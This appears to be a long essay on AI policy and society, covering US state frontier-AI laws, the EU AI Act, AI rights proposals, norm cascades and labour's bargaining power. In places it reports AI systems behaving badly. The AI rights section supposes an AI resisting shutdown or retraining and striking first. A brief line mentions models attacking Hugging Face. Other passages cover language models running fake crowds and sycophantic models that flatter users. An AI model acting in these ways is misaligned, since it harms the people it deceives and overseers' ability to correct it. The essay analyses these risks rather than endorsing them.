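The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act should outlast the politicians who passed it, because amending it takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and national governments. The Commission's AI Office, which has its own staff, should also help the Act last. Governments were still able to delay the high-risk requirements, which nobody had yet begun to rely on.

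In the United States, state governments have acted first. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and address catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. The heaviest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In force | Time allowed to report a serious incident | Main addition |
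|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Public safety frameworks |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office that can make rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly outside audits |

California's law mostly requires certain conduct, so the fewest jobs depend on it. Its best protection may be that other states copied it.

Of the three laws, New York's has the best chance of producing an official like the factory inspector Leonard Horner. It created an office called DIGIT within the state's financial regulator. The office can write new rules, so the law can change without another vote in the legislature (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is tiny so far and made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul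 announces*, 2026). But the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help the office review companies' frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, which could help it survive a federal law.

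Illinois requires companies to hire outside auditors every year from January 2028 and to publish summaries of the findings (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make highly subjective judgements (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Audit firms will soon have a financial reason to support keeping the requirement, whether or not the audits are any good. Unlike the factory inspectors of 1833, who were paid by the state, these auditors will depend on the companies for their fees.

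In New York and Illinois, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading laboratories it is trivial. The laws may influence companies more by forcing them to write down promises that investors, journalists and courts can check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

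Congress could still override all three, because a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

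Pressure can weaken a law that has few defenders, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed an act against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker act. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new act dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

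Congress is now debating whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which state laws could not exceed, or a floor, which they could. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an accident, New York's stricter 72-hour rule would survive only under a floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June 2026 draft that would override state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed turning it into a floor.

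Industry wants one set of rules because fifty sets are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA projects using its own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that states could not respond to new risks during a freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said on a panel that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

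Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a ceiling less likely. They will hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can still veto any that pass. Two of the three people on Keith's panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Until it does, the federal challenge to state laws depends largely on an executive order, which the next president could revoke in a day.

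The White House has also tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

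The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Nothing would stop a company from dropping these promises, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and a new president would not have to care about them. The teams and auditors might outlast the accord if state laws require the same work.

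### Laws that would change the structure of society

All these laws regulate companies within the existing order. Some legal scholars and economists have proposed changing that order, including what AI systems may do for their owners, what the systems themselves may own, and who pays for the state.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that the law require AI agents, especially those doing government work, to refuse illegal orders. The proposal would give AI systems legal duties without giving them rights. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders today, and a ruler who replaced them with perfectly obedient machines would no longer face that restraint. Suppose a minister tells an agent to remove 50,000 opposition voters from the electoral roll without the legally required notice. A merely obedient agent would comply, but a law-following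 one would refuse, and the minister would have to find thousands of willing people or change the law in public.

The main objection is that the minister may be able to change the law. If his party controls parliament, it can repeal the notice requirement, and the agent will then remove the voters, whereas a human clerk might still have delayed. People have also improved bad laws by breaking them, as Americans did when they sheltered runaway slaves, and machines that enforced every statute exactly would leave less room for that. The proposal offers much less protection against rulers who write the law than against those who break it. It would therefore work best in a country whose courts and constitution already limit what a majority can do.

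Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose giving some advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, in order to make humans safer. They argue that a system whose goals differ from ours would expect people to switch it off or retrain it, and people would expect it to resist, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

As an invented example, suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose the two sides can also trade if both hold back, and that trade is worth 2 to each. Each side then gets 5 if both hold back, which is more than the 4 it would get from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein think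 a promise to treat AI kindly would not achieve this, because people might break it. People would have a reason to respect a contract that continues to benefit them.

The argument depends on people having something to sell. If AI systems came to do everything better and more cheaply, trade might be worth only 0.5 to them, and peace would then be worth 3.5, again less than attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a much more productive party can gain from trade by leaving some tasks to others, as a surgeon gains by hiring a typist. That holds as long as the typist's work is worth more than the food, land and energy needed to support her. A further, political objection is that systems able to own property might come to own most of it, and could hire lawyers to defend the law that made them legal persons. If the rights turned out to be a mistake, taking them back could start the conflict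 they were supposed to prevent.

A tax on income from capital or AI is the most conventional of the three ideas. In the earlier payroll-tax example, AI left the state 16 short of what it needed, while non-wage income grew to 160. A 10% tax on that income would close the gap.

The usual objection is that such a tax slows growth, and this could matter more with AI than it does now. In Korinek's model, machines can build more machines, so growth is limited only by how much people reinvest. If owners earn 20% a year and reinvest all of it, the stock of machines grows about 38-fold in twenty years. If the state taxes that income at 10% and spends the revenue, the stock grows at 18% a year, or about 27-fold over the same period. The country would still be far richer, so it might gladly accept the slower growth.

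In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest taxing consumption first, since that doesn't tax reinvested income. If AI systems use most of what they produce to expand themselves, revenue from a consumption tax will fall relative to output. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems directly, and they compare choosing the rate to deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best rate depends on how much people value income now over income later, which economists can't decide for them.

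Data centres can move more easily than workers, so a country that taxed AI heavily on its own might lose them to a neighbour that did not. Countries can agree on a minimum rate, and in 2021 more than 130 accepted a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large companies. The United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based, later negotiated an exemption from key parts of the tax for its multinationals.

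## Cultural change and how norms spread

A parliament can tax AI companies and pay every citizen a dividend, but it cannot make people respect someone who lives on the dividend, because that respect depends on norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors, parents or states.

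Suppose people in a country disapprove of healthy adults who have no job. Their disapproval makes working a norm. It would be a law only if officials could fine people for being idle. If a man still sets his alarm for six long after his job disappeared, and nobody minds if he sleeps until nine, he has a habit. If he thinks idleness is shameful but has no idea whether anyone agrees, he has a private opinion.

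Excuses are good evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea. It would have had no reason to do so if nobody thought mines were wrong. Similarly, someone who told strangers he was "between jobs" in a country with almost no jobs would be responding to a norm that people should work.

### How a norm becomes common sense

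Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade people who hold a different norm to adopt theirs, and they often have to behave badly by the standards of their day. British suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, had to convince army commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work through, and Dunant helped to found what became the Red Cross.

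The second stage is a cascade, in which others adopt the norm quickly and with much less persuasion. Among states, the cascade rarely starts until about a third have adopted the norm. Governments then follow partly to belong among respectable states, and partly because their leaders want others to think well of them. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed 82 years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to win over twenty countries. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some where nobody at home was pressing for it. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

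The theory describes successes better than it predicts them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. Many norms never tip. The international campaign against alcohol failed, although it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes. Their evidence also comes from states, which are few and watch one another closely, so applying it to millions of individuals is reasoning by analogy.

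### Views that people hide

Some cascades happen because people stop hiding what they already thought. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted it could succeed, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

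*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) explains unexpected revolutions by distinguishing a person's private preference from the one she expresses in public. When she decides what to say, she weighs her reputation against the discomfort of lying. She ignores whether a revolution would be good for the country, because her own voice will hardly affect the outcome.

In a simplified version of his model, a good reputation might be worth twice the share of people who publicly agree with you, and complete honesty might be worth 1. If a woman who wholly rejects the norm against idleness expects a share S of the population to speak out against it, she gets 2(1 − S) by keeping quiet and 2S + 1 by speaking, so she speaks once S passes 25%. For a man with milder objections, honesty might be worth 0.75 if he speaks and 0.25 if he keeps quiet, so he waits until S passes 37.5%. Most of the country could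 therefore privately reject the norm while everyone publicly defends it. If an event then led people to expect 30% to speak out, the strongest objectors would do so, and if there were enough of them, the milder ones would follow.

Revolutions are a poor test of this account because their outcomes also depend on whether governments use force. Leipzig's Monday demonstrations of 1989 grew to more than 300,000 people, according to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, and hidden discontent probably explains part of that growth. But East Germans had also protested in 1953 and been crushed by Soviet troops, while in 1989 nobody gave the order to shoot.

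*Misperceived Social Norms*, by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), provides cleaner evidence from Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them how many of their neighbours actually agreed, without arguing about women's work. Some months later, about 16% of those men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

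### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled groups whose members have different thresholds, meaning the number of others they need to see act before they join in. In his example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

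If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins after seeing only one rioter, and the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. In general, if r is the share of people acting now and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r, the share acting in the next round is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) equals r.

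The exact result depends on people following their thresholds perfectly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make mistakes, most often when the number of people acting was close to their threshold. At one of the noise levels they used, someone who needs to see two rioters would join after seeing one about 45% of the time. That is usually enough to keep a riot growing when it is one person short of the next threshold, and most of the unpredictability disappeared. They still agree with Granovetter that observers cannot infer what people want from what a crowd does. If all 100 people are eager to act but each needs to see one other person go first, the crowd may do nothing.

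### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a small group that never gives in can change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both players won 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Planted players then used a different name, such as "Mary", in every remaining round.

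In the five groups where planted players made up 21% or less of the total, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where planted players made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. One group that kept the old name had just one fewer planted player than a group that switched.

A simple rule, using the name heard most often from the last dozen or so partners, predicted about 80% of the players' choices. If 15% of players always say "Mary", a player will hear it from at least seven of twelve partners only about once in 1,500 times, but if 25% always say it, that rises to about once in 70. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so the effect of a slightly larger minority compounds. Campaigners may therefore see little progress until they are close to the threshold. "At 24 percent—just below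 the threshold—you don't see very much effect," Centola told Scientific American for *The 25% Revolution*.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold from this game to hold everywhere. In simulations in their *Supplementary Materials*, it rises to about 40% if people remember their last 100 partners, and falls below 10% if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. The players also had no reason to care what the face was called. Nobody lost status or income because of the new name, and no second group worked to keep the old one, whereas real norms usually have such defenders. Although the experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, it is weak evidence about where they lie for a norm such as the duty to work.

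### Was the end of slavery bound to happen?

In 1750 slavery was legal across the European colonies in the Americas, and few people in Europe campaigned against it. In 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. People who live after transformative AI can expect more moral changes this large if abolition was inevitable once societies grew richer, but not if it depended on a few people and events.

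Britain had the largest popular movement against slavery. Campaigners founded a national society against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were by then in decline and that industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

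Many British people disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that a movement against it formed in the 1780s because of the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, which made slavery a question of national honour, and after losing the war some British people wanted to prove their country's virtue. Opposing the slave trade also brought prestige to Quakers and evangelicals who had other religious aims. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, planters in Virginia and Jamaica could have resisted abolition together.

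MacAskill builds on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and argues that slavery might have lasted far longer, perhaps even to the present. The Dutch example supports his case, because the Netherlands had a rich commercial economy built on wage labour at home but no mass movement against slavery, and it kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Nazi Germany later forced millions of people to work in modern factories, which shows that forced labour is compatible with industry.

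Better structural explanations hold even if slavery was profitable. David Brion Davis argued that antislavery suited employers in Britain because it made wage labour look like freedom. Britain also had newspapers, a literate public and a Parliament that accepted petitions, and about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Enslaved people also applied pressure by rebelling. They overthrew slavery in Haiti, and up to 60,000 rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery. The Jamaican revolt fits Acemoglu and colleagues' view that rulers give way when threatened.

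A third explanation is that a norm's content affects how well it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people and norms of legal equality spread especially well across cultures. They also cite Richard Price's objection that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many other weapons that states still allow.

The number of countries that abolished slavery can't show whether abolition was inevitable, because the abolitions were not independent of one another. Britain, for example, used its navy and diplomats to press Brazil and other countries to stop trading in slaves. The evidence is fairly strong that the timing of abolition depended on events that could have gone differently, and strong that economic interest alone did not end British slavery. The claim that slavery could have lasted until today is much more speculative, since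 other pressures against it would have continued. Even a fifty-year delay would have meant slavery for millions more people. Similarly, a country that AI makes rich could keep a cruel practice for generations if nobody happened to organise against it.

### Polls and a letter from the laboratories

Americans were uneasy about AI before the politics of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected AI to improve it. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if they slowed AI development. Opinion varies between countries, and Pew found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited.

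These surveys predate the strongest current models, though the votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that the unease has lasted. They measure something close to Kuran's private preferences, because people answer a pollster without their neighbours listening, but they reveal little about norms. To learn whether there is a norm against letting AI write a eulogy, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would think less of a son who did it, and whether they believe others would.

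Employees of the AI companies tried to change a norm of their own industry in July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research might move too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, and the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

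Kuran's theory helps explain why a letter might matter even if it changed nobody's mind. A researcher who wanted the industry to slow down could not easily tell how many of her colleagues agreed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

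The open letter's wording attracted signatories who disagree with one another. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, liked the choice of "pacing" over "pause" and the request for tools to use later rather than a slowdown now. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Broad wording therefore attracts more signatures, but makes it harder to tell what each signatory wants.

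OpenAI and Anthropic quickly welcomed the idea, and Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace itself (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). When Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in September, several competitors supported him. The letter's contribution is hard to judge, because only days before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Many of the signatories also run these companies, so they were partly asking someone else to restrain them.

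They had a reason to ask, since a company that slowed down alone would be like the farmer who cleans the silted channel alone. A norm can change such incentives if people who break it lose more than they gain. A farmer who stayed at home ended up 8 coins better off than one who cleaned, so he would have cleaned the channel without any fine if his neighbours' scorn had felt worse than losing 8 coins. An AI company that races ahead might gain billions. Scorn could still hurt it if its best researchers refused to work there, but that threat weakens as AI takes over the research.

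### Machines that persuade

Norm entrepreneurs have always had to persuade people, and AI is now very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In text conversations, the canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The researchers had already found that AI was more persuasive than laypeople and elite competitive debaters.

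A separate experiment used real donations to charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points over a control group. The AI's estimated gain was much larger, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 26.0 points. This result matters more than the one on attitudes because donors give up money. But canvassers usually work by voice, often face to face, so typing may have kept them from using some of their skills.

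Persuasion by AI can also last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

These experiments changed what individuals thought or did, one at a time, but none measured a change in a norm, which also depends on what people expect of one another. AI could influence those expectations by faking a crowd. Suppose an online forum has 1,000 members, 60 of whom are committed to a new norm. Raising that camp to 25% of the forum would take 254 fake accounts. A language model could run them and keep them all committed indefinitely, much like the planted players in Centola's experiment. Centola and colleagues raised the possibility that governments would use planted accounts this way. Whether it would work on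 a norm people care about is a guess. People who suspected a fake crowd might also start to discount real ones, which would make it harder for honest campaigners to show how much support they have.

### What AI might do to culture

AI could speed up moral change by making it easier to find good arguments and test old beliefs against them, though it is disputed whether people would then converge on the same moral views. AI also lets people explore an unpopular view without anyone they know finding out. In Kuran's model, this would change private opinions faster than public ones. This is conjecture, but norms might then last longer and collapse more suddenly.

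An AI adviser that flatters its users would slow moral change. A slave owner with such an adviser, for example, might never have heard a serious objection to slavery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also preferred the flattering model, so a company that wants to keep its customers may have little reason to make its model less flattering.

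The evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is better, though it comes from small tasks. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writers could use ideas from an AI model, but those stories were also more alike. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had biased towards one answer. People who used the assistant wrote more in favour of that answer, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

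If hundreds of millions of people used the same few assistants, small shifts of this kind could add up. If companies sold assistants with different opinions or adapted each one to its user, the shifts could cancel out, or opinion might splinter. Nobody has measured these effects across a whole society.

Uniformity could hold back moral change even if it made the average person kinder. Granovetter's first crowd rioted because its members had different thresholds, and above all because one of them was willing to start alone. Suppose AI advice drew everyone towards moderation, so that each of the 100 people would join a good cause once ten others had. The average threshold would fall from 49.5 to 10, but nobody would ever start. The Quaker Benjamin Lay denounced slave owners in Pennsylvania half a century before the British campaign. He once splashed a meeting with red juice to represent the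 blood of slaves, and a sensible AI assistant would probably have advised him not to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, raises the further worry that culture could drift away from what people need. Until now, culture has needed people to pass it on, and customs or beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to lose them. This protection was never reliable, as centuries of foot-binding show, and it would weaken further if AI systems produced most of culture and passed it on to one another. In a 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, groups of language models playing a naming game settled on shared conventions without human involvement, and a committed minority could overturn them. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the models were agreeing on names, not values. People would also keep some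 influence over culture as long as they decided what to pay for.

AI companions could affect human culture sooner, because people already use them. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried one. A companion that never tires or disapproves might comfort someone whom a harsh norm has shut out, such as a man ashamed of having no job. But he might then have less reason to look for others in his position, and campaigns against a norm usually begin when such people find one another. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more.

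## Whether people keep the means to change society when AI replaces labour

People who changed their societies in the past usually had something that others needed. The mill workers who wanted a ten-hour day could stop the mills, and Uber's founders could offer rides that New Yorkers preferred. In a December 2024 essay published as L Rudolf L, Rudolf Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would leave most people with nothing that others need. He accepts that AI could end poverty, but he worries that society might become permanently static, with whoever was rich or powerful when the technology arrived still in charge generations later.

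In his account, AI would let people with money buy talent that is now hard to buy, and workers would lose the leverage their work gives them. Governments would then have less reason to invest in their citizens, and newcomers could no longer beat incumbents. Critics have disputed every step, with varying success. Both sides are extrapolating, because every society we can study has needed workers.

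### Buying talent

Samuel Langley built an aeroplane with $50,000 from the US War Department. It crashed into the Potomac twice in 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew one they had paid for with profits from their bicycle shop. Laine's modern example is Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had more money than SpaceX for most of its history and employs nearly as many people, but SpaceX has far outperformed it.

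Laine thinks the rich cannot simply hire such people, because talent is rare and an employer needs some of it to recognise it in others. Talented people also tend to care about things other than pay. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025, and several refused. AI would remove these obstacles. An investor who can't tell a good researcher from a bad one could rent a copy of the model that made the last breakthrough. His competitors could all do the same, which would push the price down, and the copies could also be used for dull work. A fund that now backs a founder might instead pay for hundreds of companies run by AI.

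One reply is that "capital" is too broad a category to show who would gain. If everyone can rent the same AI researcher, the advantage passes to whoever owns what is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth refineries. This could divide the people who are rich now. Walmart and most of Amazon's business need shoppers with money, so a collapse in wages would set them against companies that mainly sell to other AI companies. Laine answers that chip factories and power stations are capital too. That supports his claim that owners would gain at workers' expense, but not his claim that the same owners would keep their position. But a conflict between retailers and refinery owners would not by itself help people who own neither kind of business.

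Cheap talent could also help people with little money, at least for a while. A tenant could use a good AI model to answer the paperwork that a landlord's lawyers use to wear her down. Laine agrees that this would be a large benefit.

By 2026 AI had replaced some paid talent, but not most of it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that large companies will first hire fewer junior staff, then stop hiring them, and later lay off more senior staff, often using a recession as an excuse. Employment figures so far fit the start of that sequence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement", and higher interest rates or earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the gap.

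Companies are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Smaller firms lower the overall figures. On one Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If money could already buy most of the talent a business needs, we would expect a clearer effect on profits. Laine's first premise is therefore still a forecast, though the past year's jump in the Remote Labor Index makes it harder to dismiss.

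### What a strike is worth

Suppose a country has an output of 100, and 60 of it would disappear if everyone stopped working. Workers demand a concession that would cost the owners 20, and there is an even chance of a general strike if the owners refuse. Refusing would cost the owners 30 on average, so they agree. In general, owners agree when the chance of a strike multiplied by the output that depends on labour is more than the cost of the concession.

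| | Output | Labour's contribution | Chance of a strike | Expected loss from refusing | Response to a demand for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are needed | 100 | 60 | 1/2 | 30 | Grant it |
| AI does most work | 100 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 | Refuse it |
| Workers are needed, but surveillance deters strikes | 100 | 60 | 1/4 | 15 | Refuse it |
| AI does most work and the country is far richer | 1,000 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 | Depends on votes or goodwill |

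The two refusals match two dangers that *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes without a formal model. AI and robots could make workers unnecessary, and AI could make protest rarer. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Carvalho thinks European elites shared power partly because they feared unrest. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. He adds that people might lose interest in protest if AI gave each of them an entertaining virtual world.

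In Carvalho's scenario, the power to strike would pass to the companies that supply AI. If a country's offices and factories all ran on a few American models, the suppliers could stop them by cutting off access, much as striking railwaymen once stopped the trains. This depends on AI remaining expensive to develop. Carvalho wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train, and he thought this made cheap, widely available AI more likely. Cheap AI would weaken the suppliers, but it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power, since every employer could then afford to replace them.

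Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and the last row of the table shows one reason to expect something better. There, the owners have as little to fear from a strike as before, but a concession of 20 costs only 2% of output. A party might offer that to win an election, or the owners might pay it because they don't want their neighbours to starve. But if people want a fixed share of the country's income, the cost rises with output, and one-fifth of 1,000 is 200. A demand for control over the AI systems might be even harder to meet, because the owners would be giving up what makes them secure.

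The rich may also give a great deal away. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before everyone on Earth could receive $500,000. That would take nearly three centuries at 4% annual growth, but only 16 years if the economy doubled every year. Critics doubt that generosity towards distant strangers would survive the cultural changes that advanced AI is likely to bring. Such generosity may be peculiar to some modern societies rather than a reliable result of wealth. Laine's own reservation is that even a large gift gives the recipient no power over the giver, who can stop giving at any time, which is the same commitment problem the Luddites faced.

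Carvalho thinks goodwill would fade as the rich lost contact with everyone else. A feudal lord was harsh, but he dealt every day with a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to protect them. A future family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, and the robots could grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would need no staff or customers, so a government would have no sales or wages to tax. Such complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely, since the robots would need chips, metals and repairs that few families could provide alone. Carvalho also considers a few thousand rich households trading with one another, which is easier to imagine, but a government that still had the power to tax them could tax that trade.

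### Governments that do not need their citizens

Drago and Laine extend the argument from employers to governments. They think powerful organisations treat people well because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power, through votes or revolt. Suppose schooling a child costs the state 100 and raises her lifetime earnings by 400. If the state taxes those extra earnings at 30%, it collects 120, which is more than it spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 50, the state collects only 15. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them.

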